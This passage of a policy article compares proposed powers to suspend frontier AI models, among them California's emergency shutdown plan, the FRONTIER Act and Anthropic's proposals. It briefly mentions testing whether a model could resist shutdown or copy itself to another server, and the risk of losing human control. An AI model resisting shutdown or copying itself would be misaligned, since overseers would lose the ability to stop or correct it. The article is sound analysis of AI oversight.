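Amodei also proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses an advanced new model to improve future models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait. This narrower suspension would apply to every company automatically, so nobody would have to prove that a particular model is dangerous. But it is meant to keep AI research from getting ahead of human supervision, and it would not stop a hacker from using the model.

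Anthropic also changed its position on state laws. The October draft would have overridden some of them, including California's, but Amodei now wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they follow the new rules.

### California's emergency shutdowns

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, presented a plan on 18 November that would let state officials order the immediate shutdown of an AI system. According to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, they could do this if the system posed an imminent danger and its developer could not or would not contain it. *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, a UA.News article relaying a report by the Turkish agency Anadolu, says officials would need "compelling evidence" of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious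 risk of losing human control.

The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it while the case continued. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. These limits are close to the EU's proportionality test, and the June order had no comparable requirement. Afterwards, the state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate what had happened.

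Companies would have to draw up shutdown plans with cloud providers for stopping training, disabling autonomous agents and cutting off access, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. Independent experts would test the plans regularly, partly to check that a model could not resist the shutdown or copy itself to another server. The state could also cap the use of AI to design new AI, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

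The recommendations are not yet law. Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office. Legislators return on 7 December, so they would have about two weeks to pass it. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has said he intends to work with legislators to turn the recommendations into law.

The original FRONTIER Act would override California's rules on audits and incident reports, but a shutdown power does not clearly fall under any subject the act reserves for the federal government. The act's ban on other ways of restricting models applies only to federal officials. If both proposals passed, the federal government and California might each be able to suspend the same model under different tests.

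### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who can stop a model | Trigger and evidence | Duration | Review | Developers covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export order of June 2026 | Commerce Department | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence; evidence unpublished | Until further notice | Very limited | One |
| Executive order of 2 June | Nobody | Classified tests decide which models it covers | Up to 30 days of early access | No enforceable rights | Volunteers |
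| White House accord | Nobody | None | No suspension power | None | Six signatories |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | "Necessary and appropriate" | No fixed limit | EU courts | Providers on the EU market |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk; written finding for a final order | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | Hearing first, court after a final order | All above 10²⁶ training operations |
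| Anthropic's October draft | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent catastrophic risk | Not reported | A judge decides beforehand | Frontier developers |
| California's plan | State officials | Imminent catastrophe or serious risk of lost control | Until the danger passes | Court, while the order applies | Large developers |
| Amodei's November plan | Possibly CAISI | Capabilities ahead of safeguards | Not reported | Not reported | Developers of the most advanced models |

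A law can cover every developer and still allow unequal treatment, because each suspension order names particular models. The FRONTIER Act's emergency section does not require the Secretary to test comparable models from rival companies before or after suspending one company's model. The bill reduces this risk a little by requiring a technical assessment before a final order if the Secretary has published assessment methods. If two models had the same results under the same method, the Secretary would find it harder to justify suspending only one.

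### How the June dispute might have gone

If the FRONTIER Act had applied on 12 June, the Secretary could still have restricted both models that evening. He would have had to describe the danger "with reasonable particularity" and state what would end the order. Anthropic could have requested a hearing at once and seen the information behind the order, perhaps including the NSA's review. But the Secretary could have taken until 12 July to decide, and the provisional order could then have lasted until 19 July. The actual suspension ended on 30 June, so the dispute might well have ended before the hearing did. Anthropic would have gained more from learning why the order was imposed and what would lift it than from the right to appeal.

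Anthropic's draft would have required the department to persuade a judge before the models went offline. The department would probably have failed on the published evidence, because weaker models reproduced the results in Amazon's report, which is hard to reconcile with an imminent catastrophe. Officials might have won if they had shown the judge secret evidence that the bypass unlocked everything Mythos could do.

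California's test would have led to a different argument. Anthropic had not agreed to withdraw Fable 5, so officials could have claimed that the company "would not" contain the danger. Anthropic would have answered that there was no catastrophic danger.

### Speed and a judge's approval

Officials who want speed and discretion have a serious argument against requiring a judge's approval first. If a hostile state is already using a model to break into power companies, every hour spent preparing a court application helps the attacker. Judges are also rarely experts on exploits. The technical evidence may be a few hours old and highly classified, and the agency that collected it may be the only one able to explain it.

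The cost of waiting for a judge's approval depends on how the harm is spread over time. In the invented example used earlier, a 30-day suspension had a net benefit of $120 million when attackers had no good substitutes and a net loss of $90 million when only attackers had them. If these effects are spread evenly, each day of suspension gains $4 million or loses $3 million. If a judge takes one day and always decides correctly, and a mistaken order without a judge lasts the full 45 days, prior approval costs $4 million for each justified order and saves $135 million for each mistaken one. Requiring approval is then worthwhile unless officials are right at least 34 or so times for every time they are wrong.

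That calculation favours the judge only because it spreads the harm evenly over time. In an attack already under way, most of the damage might happen on the first day. A sensible compromise would let officials act alone for perhaps three days and require a judge's approval to continue the suspension. Officials could still stop an attack immediately, but a model would not stay offline for 45 days on a weak case.

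Both federal bills also set the threshold too high. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent testing of AI, supports the FRONTIER Act but objects that the strongest tools become available only once a catastrophe is imminent (Fathom, 2026). It wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps in their safeguards earlier. If officials have no lawful way to deal with a smaller danger, they are more likely to use informal pressure or look for another law, as they did in June. A graded power would be better, with a low threshold for ordering a test or blocking one function for a few days and a high one for taking a whole model offline.

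### Who writes the rules and who applies them

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that rules for frontier developers let the biggest companies shape the law and keep out competitors that can't afford as many lawyers. Anthropic's draft does propose terms for the company's own regulation, but its threshold is nearly the same as the one in the FRONTIER Act and in California's existing law. Its most important addition, the judge's prior approval, makes it harder for the government to obtain a suspension. Smaller companies would also avoid most of the federal duties, because the FRONTIER Act requires audits only from developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. A new competitor would face those costs only once it was large enough to afford lawyers.

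Le Pogam's other criticism is harder to answer. He says that Amodei writes at length about making AI behave well but not about the officials who would have the power to suspend it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary, a political appointee, would hold that power. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Secretary Lutnick's family influenced his decisions on chip exports. No finding is publicly known, but the inquiry shows why outsiders would want a check on whoever holds the office. The bill provides some checks, including notice to Congress within three days of each order, but an independent hearing officer would be a stronger one.

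The people who supply the evidence also need to be independent. Rif Saurous of the testing organisation METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers so they keep getting work. California's experts therefore suggest that state officials might assign auditors to companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Anthropic's draft would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. That would remove the most direct incentive to report good results, but an evaluator that finds too many problems could still lose its next contract.

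The Trump administration opposes most of these binding limits. Its legislative blueprint in March proposed that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). Trump has since warned that strict rules would slow American companies and help China catch up. Yet his administration imposed the most severe restriction on a model so far, so it evidently objects less to stopping models than to a law governing when it may do so.

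In the November elections, Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats for the Congress that begins in January. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, so a law that Trump opposed would need substantial Republican support. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, favours a law that would let the government halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks.

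### Open models

California's plan would require companies to show that they can shut their models down in an emergency. Developers who publish their models' weights have particular reason to worry, because they can't shut down copies on other people's computers. If the rule covered those copies, it would effectively ban publishing the weights of large models. The state acknowledges in its report that models already running on independent servers are hard to disable.

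SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a shutdown capability only for models and copies under the developer's control. The same limit would protect open models now, but it would also exempt the copies that attackers are most likely to use.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary block the publication of a model's weights. After publication, an order would bind the developer and anyone who knowingly acted with it, but probably not a stranger who had downloaded a copy. Since the power is useful mainly before publication, the Secretary would often have to decide without any evidence of real misuse. Supporters of open models can fairly object that "imminent" is a poor test for a model that nobody outside the company has used. Their opponents can reply that the test is most useful just before release.

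### Allies and developers abroad

A government has more power over a model if it governs the developer than if it governs only some of the customers. The United States can make Anthropic switch off a model worldwide. The EU can remove the model from the European market, but Article 93 gives it no way to keep an American model available there. When European officials pressed Anthropic in the spring to give important European companies access to Mythos, the White House decided the matter. The 2 June order makes this influence more regular by letting US officials help choose which partners get a covered model first.

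Anthropic and OpenAI are based in California, so a state order to shut down one of their models could also cut off users abroad, such as a hospital in Manchester or a bank in Seoul. The British and South Korean governments would then have to raise the matter with a state government, which does not conduct foreign policy.

Allies could ask for exemptions in advance. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary limit an order to certain categories of people, so allied testing agencies and hospitals repairing their software could keep access to a model. The same clause would let the Secretary cut off only foreigners, as Lutnick tried to do. The bill doesn't require either limit, and it gives only the developer a right to a hearing.

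American orders do not bind developers in China, and Amodei estimates that leading US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A 45-day halt to development would use up roughly an eighth to a quarter of that lead, and a series of 90-day renewals could use up all of it within a year. Stopping only the release of a finished model need not slow research. The risk of losing the lead is therefore a reason for strict time limits on any power to stop training, but a weaker argument against brief suspensions of public access.

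Amodei wants to protect the lead by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and ending Chinese developers' remote access to data centres abroad. He argues that American companies could then develop their models more carefully. The government's recent policy has been mixed. According to Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May, but none had shipped by then. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipments of its H200 chip. In November, the department issued a rule against renting restricted chips through overseas data centres, and members of both parties were trying to add stricter controls to the annual defence bill.
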